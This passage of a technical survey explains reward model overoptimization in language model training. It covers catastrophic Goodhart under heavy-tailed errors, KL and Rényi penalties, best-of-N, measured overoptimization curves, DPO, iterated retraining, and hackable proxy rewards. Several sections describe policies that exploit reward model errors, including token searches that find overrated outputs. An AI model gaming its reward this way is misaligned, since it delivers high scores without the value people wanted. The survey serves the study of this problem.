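For example, suppose every score is at least 1 and the chance that a score exceeds t is 1/t³, which makes the average score 1.5. The policies below use c = √t.

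| Threshold t | Share of outputs scoring above t | Gain in average score | KL divergence (nats) | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 15 | 1.06 | 10⁴ |
| 10,000 | 1% | 150 | 0.22 | 10⁸ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.034 | 10¹² |

The average score rises without limit as the KL divergence K goes to zero, but the true reward can't rise with it if its own tails are light. For a normal true reward with a standard deviation of 1, the entropy inequality limits the gain to √(2K), which is 0.26 in the last row and goes to zero as K does, so almost all of the gain in score is then error.

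The construction works for language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of complete texts corresponds to some policy that picks one token at a time.

Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a forum post on the same work, the name alludes to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on a new task completely loses its ability to do an old one. Similarly, optimization here ends up achieving nothing, but it doesn't drive the true reward to minus infinity.

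### Light-tailed errors that are independent of true reward

For light tails, Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite. If V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the true reward of the best policy under a KL penalty rises without limit as β approaches zero. The weight exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), and because X is independent of V, the second factor doesn't affect how V is distributed. The policy therefore gets exactly the true reward it would have got from training on V itself with the same β. The error only adds to the KL divergence. (Strictly, the tails must be thin enough for a best policy to exist at every β.)

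They find the same split for a policy that samples only outputs scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. As the threshold rises, true reward grows without limit if the errors are very light-tailed, but returns to its average under the reference policy if their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of V. In the heavy-tailed case, an extreme score almost always comes from one huge error, so it carries hardly any information about V.

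Exponential errors fall between these cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a true reward spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the average error is 0.1, the average true reward of the selected outputs levels off at 0.90 once the score threshold for selection passes 1. For power-law errors, they estimate that selecting fewer than the top 14% of outputs can do harm even when the score has a 0.99 correlation with the true reward. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

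### Measured tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat, a chat model from Meta.

The scores from the Pythia-based model looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores for the model-written text. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. The researchers give the random-token result less weight, since a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than a random token generator.

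Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so researchers also ran a search that repeatedly swapped tokens to raise the Starling reward model's score. The best sequence it found was so improbable under the chat model that using it for 1% of outputs would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average score by only an estimated 0.026. The same divergence is enough to sample only from the top-scoring 1.6 outputs in a million. Heavy tails would have made high scores reachable with little divergence, but the high scores found by the search required a very large amount.

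Overall, the test results were consistent with these reward models having light tails, but even with the search, the tests covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs. They also measured the tails of the score, not the error. A light-tailed score usually implies a light-tailed error, though a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed true reward could in principle cancel out.

Deliberate attacks have since produced heavier tails. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to find token sequences that a widely used type of reward model overrates. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the resulting scores was clearly heavier than that of a normal distribution. However, these scores come from the trained policy, and the theorem concerns the tail under the reference policy. The experiment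 shows that training can find extreme errors, but not that ordinary outputs contain enough of them for catastrophic Goodhart to occur at a small KL divergence.

### Objections to the heavy-tailed model

A language model with a limited context has only finitely many possible inputs, so its reward model's scores have a maximum and can't be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues accept this, but argue that the theorem is still a good guide if the scores follow a heavy-tailed distribution up to very large values. The gain possible at a given KL divergence depends heavily on how large those values are. The policy that gains 150 points with a KL divergence of 0.22 nats needs outputs that score above 10,000. If the highest score were 10 points above the average and came up once in a million draws, returning such outputs 10% of the time would gain only 1 point, with a KL divergence of about 1.06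 nats.

A developer can also clip the scores to impose a maximum. This removes the heavy tail, but it causes new errors if true rewards vary that widely. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one if both fell below the clipping point.

Another objection is that the proof covers only some of the many policies that score well. With a fixed penalty and heavy-tailed scores, the average score can rise without limit, so no best policy exists and where training ends up depends on the algorithm. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence both grow, in which case true reward could grow too. They are more worried about setups that hold the KL divergence near a target. They argue that in these setups, making the errors more extreme may raise the score more easily than improving the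 outputs, but they support this with a toy model rather than a proof.

A trained policy also has to find the overrated outputs. In the second row of the table above, the reference policy produces such an output once in 10¹² draws. An algorithm that learns from its own samples would never draw one unless moderately overrated outputs led it there step by step.

The most serious objection is that errors are rarely independent of true reward. This objection makes the reassuring theorem less reliable too. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error X is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. Yet the average of V is 0.74 among outputs scoring at least 1 and only 0.34 among those scoring at least 3, because nearly all the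 highest scores belong to mediocre outputs with lucky errors. (The paper states that this average tends to 0 as the threshold rises. It actually climbs back toward 1, but it never grows without limit as it would with independent errors.)

Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though open reward models look light-tailed. Another possibility they mention is that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

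Dependence between the error and the true reward can also make heavy tails more harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct errors that have the same average and variance at every level of true reward, but whose tails are heaviest where the true reward is lowest. Selecting for a high score then drives the true reward toward minus infinity.

In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the largest errors fall mainly on outputs with little true reward, and the average true reward of the selected outputs falls to its minimum of zero as the selection threshold rises. The decline is faster in this example when the error has a lighter tail. Raising the threshold tenfold cuts the true reward to about 1/100 for a power-law error with exponent 3, and to about 1/1,000 with exponent 4. So knowing only how heavy the tail is doesn't let a developer predict how quickly true reward will fall.

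### Tails in between, and why best-of-N is less exposed

Many heavy-tailed distributions have much thinner tails than a power law. Zhang and colleagues study scores whose probability of exceeding t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants. A normal tail corresponds to θ = 2 and an exponential tail to θ = 1. Any θ below 1 allows heavy tails.

If the tail of the error is exp(−t^θ) with θ below 1, a KL cap still doesn't protect against reward model error. Moving probability c/t above the threshold t adds about (c/t) × t^θ to the KL divergence. For θ = ½ this is c/√t, which approaches zero as t rises.

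With best-of-N, by contrast, heavier tails make large errors more likely, but the average error remains limited for any fixed N. The highest of N such scores is typically around (log N)^(1/θ). For N = 1,000, this is 2.6 with normal tails (up to a constant), 6.9 with exponential tails and 48 with θ = ½.

The difference comes from the density ratio. In the second row of the power-law table, the policy makes outputs scoring above 10,000 about 10¹⁰ times as likely as before, while best-of-100 can make them at most 100 times as likely. The policy in the table gains 150 points with a KL divergence of 0.22 nats. With the same power-law scores, best-of-100 averages only 6.3 points, even though its KL divergence is 3.6 nats.

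Best-of-N can still select responses for their error rather than their true reward. It amounts to picking a score threshold at random and sampling responses that score above it, and higher thresholds become more likely as N grows. So if the errors are independent of the true reward and much heavier-tailed, the average true reward of the selected responses eventually returns to the reference policy's average.

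To get similar protection during training, Zhang and colleagues replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large density ratios. For a parameter α above 1 it is

D_α = 1/(α − 1) × log E_π[(density ratio)^(α − 1)]

At α = 2, D_α is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient, which chi-squared penalties restrain. In the power-law table, the coverage coefficient rises from 10⁴ to 10¹² as the KL divergence falls, so a cap on D₂ would exclude policies that a KL cap allows. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any θ above zero, a cap on D_α limits how far the average score can rise, and that this limit grows roughly as D_α^(1/θ).

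The bound is loose for small policy changes. It allows a gain of more than twice the scale of the scores even for a policy identical to the reference. It also limits only the gain in score, so it doesn't guarantee that true reward rises.

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues created heavy tails by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. Rényi penalties then did better than KL penalties when a stronger reward model scored the outputs. This change would not have affected which outputs best-of-N returned, because it preserves the order of the scores.

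## Measured curves of true reward against optimization

In theory, true reward can keep rising under optimization, level off or fall. Gao and colleagues measured what happens in practice, using a gold reward model in place of human labelers. Most later experiments follow their design.

### The founding experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold score, and set aside 10% of the pairs for testing. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, using either best-of-N (up to N = 60,000) or PPO, and tracked the gold score during optimization. A gold score of 1 meant one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

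Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL, where KL is the optimized policy's divergence from the initial one, these formulas fit the curves:

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted and are unrelated to the Rényi parameter α and the penalty strength β. Roughly, α determines the early rise and β the later decline.

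The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then accurately predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They didn't test the reinforcement learning formula this way. That formula also gives an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes to the policy.

### Where the curves peak

True reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero, which means α − 2βd = 0 for best-of-N and α − β log d − β = 0 for reinforcement learning. Solving for d gives the following.

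| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| d where the gold score is back to zero | α/β | e^(α/β) |
| KL at that point, relative to KL at the peak | 4 times | about 7.4 times |

(A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the peak score for best-of-N, but that is the peak's location.)

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-N. The gold score then peaks at 1 when d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. By the earlier formula, reaching that divergence takes about 150 draws. The gold score returns to zero at d = 4, a KL divergence of 16, which would take about 24 million draws.

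The peak is also very broad. The gold score stays within 10% of its maximum for d between 1.37 and 2.63, or N between about 17 and 2,800. If real curves look like this, a developer who misjudges the best N by a factor of five loses little on average. The formulas describe averages over many prompts, so the loss on an individual prompt can still be large.

Gao and colleagues suggest a cause for each constant. Regressional Goodhart, in which part of each gain in score is noise, lowers α but doesn't make true reward fall. They attribute β mainly to outputs unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy then writes answers that are much too long. These explanations are interpretations of the fit, because the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

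### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger reward models gave higher peaks in true reward. For best-of-N, both α and β changed smoothly with reward model size, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same α for all sizes and let only β fall as size increased.

In the formula for reinforcement learning, a small fall in β moves the peak much further out, because the peak's location depends exponentially on β. With α = 0.45 and β = 0.15 (again for illustration), the gold score peaks at 1.1, at a KL divergence of about 55. Cutting β by a fifth, to 0.12, raises the peak to 1.9 and moves it to a KL divergence of about 245. A modest gain in robustness could therefore allow much longer training, if the formula still holds that far out.

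More data also helped, though less regularly than larger reward models did. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693, and one pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced it only to 0.686. Four passes over the same comparisons gave a loss of 0.684 and no improvement in gold score, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave a loss of 0.655 and a much better gold score. Larger reward models didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the 2,000 threshold. This contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so the threshold may be specific to this setup.

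The researchers also guessed that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss through a larger model or more data. They found weak support for this. If it were true in general, a developer could predict overoptimization from a reward model's loss on held-out data.

Policy size had surprisingly little effect on overoptimization. As expected, a 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between reward model score and gold score was nearly the same. The researchers saw no sign that the larger policy found the reward model's errors faster. They tried only two sizes, however, and they warn that the curves could break down for systems capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

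### KL divergence as a yardstick

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Best-of-N's KL divergence grows with log N. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the last step produced, and without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A developer who found the best-of-N peak at 4 nats and then stopped reinforcement learning at 4 nats would give up most of the available gain.

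When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against the reward model's score instead, the two methods' curves looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between the scores at first but reached a higher gold score at its peak. The reward model's score is therefore a better common scale, though it still can't be used to tell where the peak is.

At any given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the reward model score but not the gold score, so the extra score was all error. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, which a developer could also achieve by stopping early. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on training settings. Penalties can still be useful, because stopping at the right point matters a lot when the gold score curve has a peak.

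### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known, skip the reward model and train the policy on comparisons directly. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the best policy weights each output of the reference policy by the exponential of its reward divided by β. Solving for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the output's density ratio, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO therefore treats the policy's log density ratios, scaled by β, as rewards and fits them to the recorded preferences.

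Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and the related methods IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With weak penalties, most runs did best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the training data, then got worse.

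The formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates well, with half the error of a curve quadratic in KL. But a curve quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N formula, fit about as well. The data show that the win rate rises and then falls as optimization increases, but not which of the two formulas describes it better.

The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, and the largest was least prone to overoptimization, especially with IPO. In the earlier experiment, policy size had only a weak effect. The results probably differ because in DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy also has the benefits of a larger reward model.

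Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the data contain two comparisons, with the first answer beating the second in one and losing to it in the other. The loss is lowest whenever the first two answers have equal rewards. A policy that splits its probability between them achieves this, and so does one that puts nearly all its probability on the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated problem, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

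### More accurate judges that train worse policies

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested whether held-out accuracy predicts the height of these curves for story writing. If it did, developers could choose reward models with an ordinary test. The study's reward models were language models that read two stories and named the better one. One kind answered at once, and the other wrote out its reasoning first. The researchers trained both kinds, in sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. They then trained policies with an online version of DPO, in which a judge compares fresh pairs of stories from the current policy.

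Judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the gold judge more often, at every size, than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained by judges that answered at once reached a higher peak. With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, those policies peaked at 961 on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, compared with 803 for policies trained by the reasoning judges.

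The policy that peaked at 803 fell to 501 by the end of training. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer a story from the peak to one from the end about 85% of the time. A policy trained against an untrained version of the same reasoning judge scored 542 at the same step, although that version agreed with the gold judge on only 60.0% of test pairs, compared with 83.2% for the trained judge. Training the judge raised the policy's peak score, so the untrained judge looks better only if the run continues too far past the peak. Some versions of the judge from partway through its own training also produced better policies than later, more accurate versions.

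These results count against the idea that equal validation loss means equal robustness. They don't show that written reasoning is harmful, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, one on labeled verdicts and the other by reinforcement learning. The researchers didn't measure why the rankings reversed, but they point out that both where and how often a judge disagrees with the gold judge matter, because different mistakes push the policy in different directions. A smaller follow-up that replaced the gold judge with another learned judge was inconclusive overall.

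### Retraining the reward model

If the decline comes from unfamiliar outputs, labeling the policy's new outputs and retraining the reward model should help. Gao and colleagues work out by how much under simple assumptions. Suppose training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, and that α and β stay the same. Each round then adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), for a total of

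gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k)

At a fixed distance d, retraining over k rounds adds βd log k to the true reward. Setting the slope to zero shows that the peak's distance and height are both k times those of a single round. The calculation effectively assumes that every round can repeat the success of the first, an assumption the researchers expect to fail beyond some number of rounds.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and 70-million-parameter reward models. Before each new round, the gold model compared outputs from the latest policy on 1,000 prompts. The gold score of first-round policies collapsed below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive beyond that point, provided that each round restarted from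 the original policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

The best results came from pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from its original state each round. Pooling also gave later reward models more data, which would help by itself. But reward models trained only on the latest comparisons, with no increase in data, also did much better than in the first round, so the new outputs helped too.

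Starting each round from the previous round's policy, as the formula for k rounds assumes, gave the worst results. These policies overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Using each round to build a better reward model and then discarding the policy worked better.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to correct the reward model without paying for new labels. They note that no realistic reward model fits human preferences perfectly everywhere, so the one that fits best on the original policy's outputs is usually not the best for the current policy's, even with unlimited data. Their method retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce. It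 also measures KL divergence from the most recent stage's policy instead of the original one.

On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the win rate according to an 8-billion-parameter gold model rose from 62.9% with PPO to 73.6% with three stages of this method, using the same number of training samples. It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from the reweighting. In a separate single run, PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with only the change in KL reference reached 67.5%, and two stages of the full method reached 68.6%. The weights in the language experiments were also almost equal, because the researchers raised them to the power 0.001 to limit their variation. This turns a density ratio of 10⁴³ into about 1.1.

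Other recent methods update the reward model continuously. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model that learns from the current policy's outputs at every step. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's internal states into the reward model so that it can adapt as the policy changes. In one of that paper's examples, the original reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. These updates don't add human judgements about the new outputs, so they provide less information for correcting such a mistake than retraining on fresh labels does.

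### How much gain a given number of comparisons allows

None of these curves says how far to optimize with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an answer from a simple model. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. The developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K, and the reference policy chooses among relevant responses without knowing their rewards. Then no method can gain more than

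σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from K on the true reward is σ√(2K), the same as for normally distributed errors. The limit from M depends on how many responses the data cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best, the developer can pick the highest of 2pM normal draws, which has an expected value of at most σ√(2 log(2pM)).

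To show that the upper limit is nearly achievable, the researchers choose about √(2M) responses and compare every pair. For example, 300,000 comparisons are enough to rank 774 responses completely. The policy then draws about e^K of the relevant responses at random and returns the highest ranked, which keeps it within the budget. The gain is about σ√(2 × min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Since log √M is half of log M, this gain falls short of the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2 when M and K are large. Noisy labels leave the scaling unchanged, because a response's approximate rank can still be estimated from its share of wins after enough comparisons.

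The result suggests setting K to about log(pM), the smallest budget that uses all the available information. But p describes how far comparisons made for one prompt carry over to another, and nobody knows its value for a real dataset. With M = 300,000, the suggested N for best-of-N sampling is about 800,000 if p is 1 and about 8,000 if p is 0.01.

To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They raised M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest average gold score across all values of N. They repeated this with an idealized form of KL-penalized training, which reweights the sampled responses by their scores.

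Without label noise, a straight line in √log M fit the peak gold score with an R² (the share of variation the fit accounts for) between 0.97 and 0.99 for all three sizes and both methods. Randomly flipping about a third of the labels, with close pairs most likely to flip, lowered R² to around 0.95 or 0.96. Straight lines in M or √M fit far worse.

More data of the same kind therefore soon helps little. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √log M by only 40%. Raising it another 40% would take about 63 billion comparisons.

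The data support slow, roughly logarithmic growth more firmly than the exact square-root formula. For the smallest reward model, a line in log M fit almost as well as √log M, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992, and slightly better with noisy labels. For the larger models, √log M fit better, but the two curves are hard to tell apart over this range.

The test also doesn't confirm the explanation behind the formula. In the theory, comparisons help only with responses that appear in them. In the experiment, the evaluation prompts and responses were new, so all of the gain came from the reward model's ability to generalize. The gold scores weren't normally distributed either. On the four prompts the researchers examined, the scores had longer tails on the low side. The formula fits anyway, which is encouraging for its use as a rule of thumb, but the test doesn't show why it works or when it would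 stop working.

### Why an ideal reward model gives a plateau

The same theory predicts that true reward levels off once K passes log(pM), rather than declining with a larger budget as other experiments found. It doesn't decline because the theory's reward model gives each response the average true reward that the comparisons imply. A policy's average score therefore equals its average true reward, so raising one raises the other.

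A decline therefore requires a reward model whose scores don't match the evidence. Uniform overconfidence can't cause a decline under best-of-N, because doubling every score leaves the order unchanged. The reward model has to rank some outputs above others that the evidence favors. Standard fitting did this in the earlier example of output Z, which got the top score after winning its only comparison. Averaging over all the scores consistent with that one win would have given Z a much lower score.

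Part of the problem is therefore how developers fit reward models. Having too few comparisons limits the possible gain, but it doesn't have to make further optimization harmful. Developers can't compute the ideal scores for language models, because that requires knowing the true distribution of rewards. But lowering scores where there is little evidence should move the curve toward a plateau.

### Gold models and human judgement

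The same rise and fall appears when people judge the outputs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers compared summaries from policies optimized to different degrees against an early reward model. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. So the decline isn't an artifact of gold models, though this experiment was too small to test a formula for the curve's shape.

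A gold model can put the peak in the wrong place because it exposes only the errors that the smaller reward model makes in imitating it. If both models score confident-sounding answers higher than people would, the gold score will keep rising as the policy becomes overconfident, and the measured peak will come too late. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may share errors, and that labelers can themselves prefer answers that only appear to be what they want. The measured peak can also come too early, since a gold model may undervalue good outputs of an unfamiliar kind.

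In one of the paper's examples, the gold score fell and then rose as best-of-n sampling drew more candidates. The prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which scored 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34, and best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes, which scored 0.55.

Reward models often agree poorly with people on single comparisons. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), several leading reward models agreed with human choices only about 55% to 63% of the time on two sets of comparisons. People also disagree with one another, so no model could reach 100%. Average rankings can be much more accurate. One reward model that agreed with only 58% of human choices on English prompts ranked language models almost as people did, with a correlation of 0.95. But none of those language models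 had been optimized against a reward model closely related to the one ranking them, which is the case that matters for overoptimization.

The choice of gold model also matters. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) found that scores from a widely used reward model based on GPT-J agreed poorly with human ratings, and advised against using it to evaluate trained policies. The gold judge that Raychev and colleagues used agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. As they point out, this doesn't show that the judge is reliable on stories from heavily optimized policies.

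An accurate gold score can still hide a growing problem if it averages all outcomes into one number. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robots trained on rewards from a visual model and measures the results directly from the simulator. Overall task success rose during training, but one kind of failure became more common.

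## Reward models that omit something valued

Collecting more comparisons reduces the random errors in a reward model, but not the errors that all the labels share. Suppose the people who compare answers never check the facts. A reward model trained on a million of their comparisons will predict their choices better than one trained on a thousand, but it still won't reward accuracy that readers can't judge without checking. A hand-written reward has the same problem if its designer leaves out something people value. The harm depends partly on whether improving what the reward covers takes resources away from what it omits.

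### Two goods that share a budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this competition for resources. People in the model value several attributes of the world and always want more of each, but a resource limit prevents all of them from increasing together. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes.

For example, suppose an assistant has 10 minutes to write a report. It spends *a* minutes adding detail and *b* minutes checking facts, and the proxy rewards only detail. The last two columns below show two possible true rewards. With √*a* + √*b*, each extra minute on a task helps less than the one before. With log *a* + log *b*, a report with no checking has a true reward of negative infinity.

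| Minutes on detail (a) | Minutes on checking (b) | √a + √b | log a + log b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | −∞ |

The proxy rises with every row. Moving the first three minutes from checking to detail also raises the true reward, because the report initially had too little detail. Moving the next three cancels that gain, and any further shift leaves the report worse than at the start.

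Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum in that state. If the assistant still spent any time on checking, it could shift some of that time to detail and raise the proxy further, so the state wouldn't be final.

The loss can be modest. With the square roots, the true reward falls only from 4.24 to 3.16. Their main theorem gives conditions under which the loss is unlimited. The true reward and the use of the limited resource must both rise continuously with every attribute. The proxy must be a fixed function that rises with every attribute it covers, and the agent must maximize it. Any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level u, the feasible states with a true reward of at least u must form a closed and bounded set.) The agent then eventually drives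 the true reward below any given level, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The logarithmic column meets these conditions if the attributes are the logarithms of the minutes.

Diminishing returns are a common reason the last condition holds. It holds if true reward and resource use are both sums over attributes, each additional unit of any attribute uses at least some minimum amount of the resource, and the true reward gained per unit of resource falls toward zero as an attribute grows.

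An omission can be harmless when returns don't diminish. If a minute of detail were always worth twice as much as a minute of checking, it would be best to spend all ten minutes on detail. A limit on how far the omitted attribute can fall also helps. If a rule required two minutes of checking, the assistant would stop at the third row, where the report is no worse than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality, full optimization produces about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. They tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each time the true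 reward ended up below its starting value.

One remedy is to change the proxy during optimization. In the report example, a supervisor could reward detail until the fifth minute, when another minute of checking becomes equally valuable, and then stop the assistant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates can guarantee improvement if the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't waste resources. Without the second assumption, the agent might destroy a lot of one good for a tiny gain in another, and the only choice with a guarantee is to switch it off immediately. The supervisor must also know which attribute matters most at each stage.

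Another remedy is to forbid any change to the omitted attributes. This prevents the loss, but in the report example it prevents any gain too, because the assistant has no spare minutes. It also requires the agent to protect things that nobody has listed.

### Proxies that can never mislead

An incomplete proxy can be safe if what it leaves out is unimportant enough. Skalse and colleagues, who defined unhackable proxies, give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable if the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean, because a set of rooms with a higher proxy score is never worth less than a set with a lower one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together.

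Treating unequal things as equal has similar effects. If the kitchen is worth 2 and the other two rooms are worth 1 and 1.5, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen even though they are worth only 2.5.

Even the safe examples become unsafe if the robot can randomize its actions. Under the proxy that omits only the kitchen, a policy that cleans just the attic 10% of the time has a proxy reward of 0.1 and a true reward of 0.1. A policy that always cleans just the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

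Skalse and colleagues proved that in every finite environment, almost every proxy is hackable over the set of all randomized policies. The only exceptions are pairs in which one reward gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically. As in the STARC results, each reward function corresponds to a direction, here in the space of occupancy measures, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state. Let p and t be unit vectors in the directions of the proxy and the true reward, with an angle θ between them. Unless θ is zero, a small step in the direction p − t raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, each in proportion to 1 − cos θ. Such a step is always possible from some randomized policy.

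Considering only policies that score almost as well as the best one, or only nearly deterministic policies, doesn't help, because the step is also possible within these sets. But if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies with different occupancy measures, some unhackable proxy always exists that isn't constant and doesn't rank the list exactly as the true reward does.

The definition is stricter than most developers need. A reward for washing dishes is hackable because a policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would score badly. But nobody expects a dishwashing robot to discover that policy and then abandon it for a higher score. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring very small losses and giving more weight to changes training is likely to make. They also stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to a bad policy, since the theorem doesn't depend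 on the path training takes.

### The path that training takes

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study the path an optimizer takes as it climbs a proxy reward. The occupancy measures that an agent can achieve form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. An optimizer that always climbs the proxy as steeply as possible moves in a straight line until it reaches a face, then has to turn and follow that face. Each turn takes it further from the direction that increases the proxy fastest, and eventually it may be reducing the true reward.

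For example, an assistant can give a long answer, a concise answer or no answer. The proxy measures how complete the answer is but not how much of the reader's time it takes.

| | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 10 | 6 |
| Concise answer | 9 | 10 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |

If the assistant starts by choosing each option a third of the time, its average true reward is 5.33. Steepest ascent on the proxy first moves probability from giving no answer to both kinds of answer. When the assistant always answers, 53% of its answers are long and 47% concise, and the average true reward is 7.89. Raising the proxy further requires replacing concise answers with long ones, which eventually reduces the true reward to 6.

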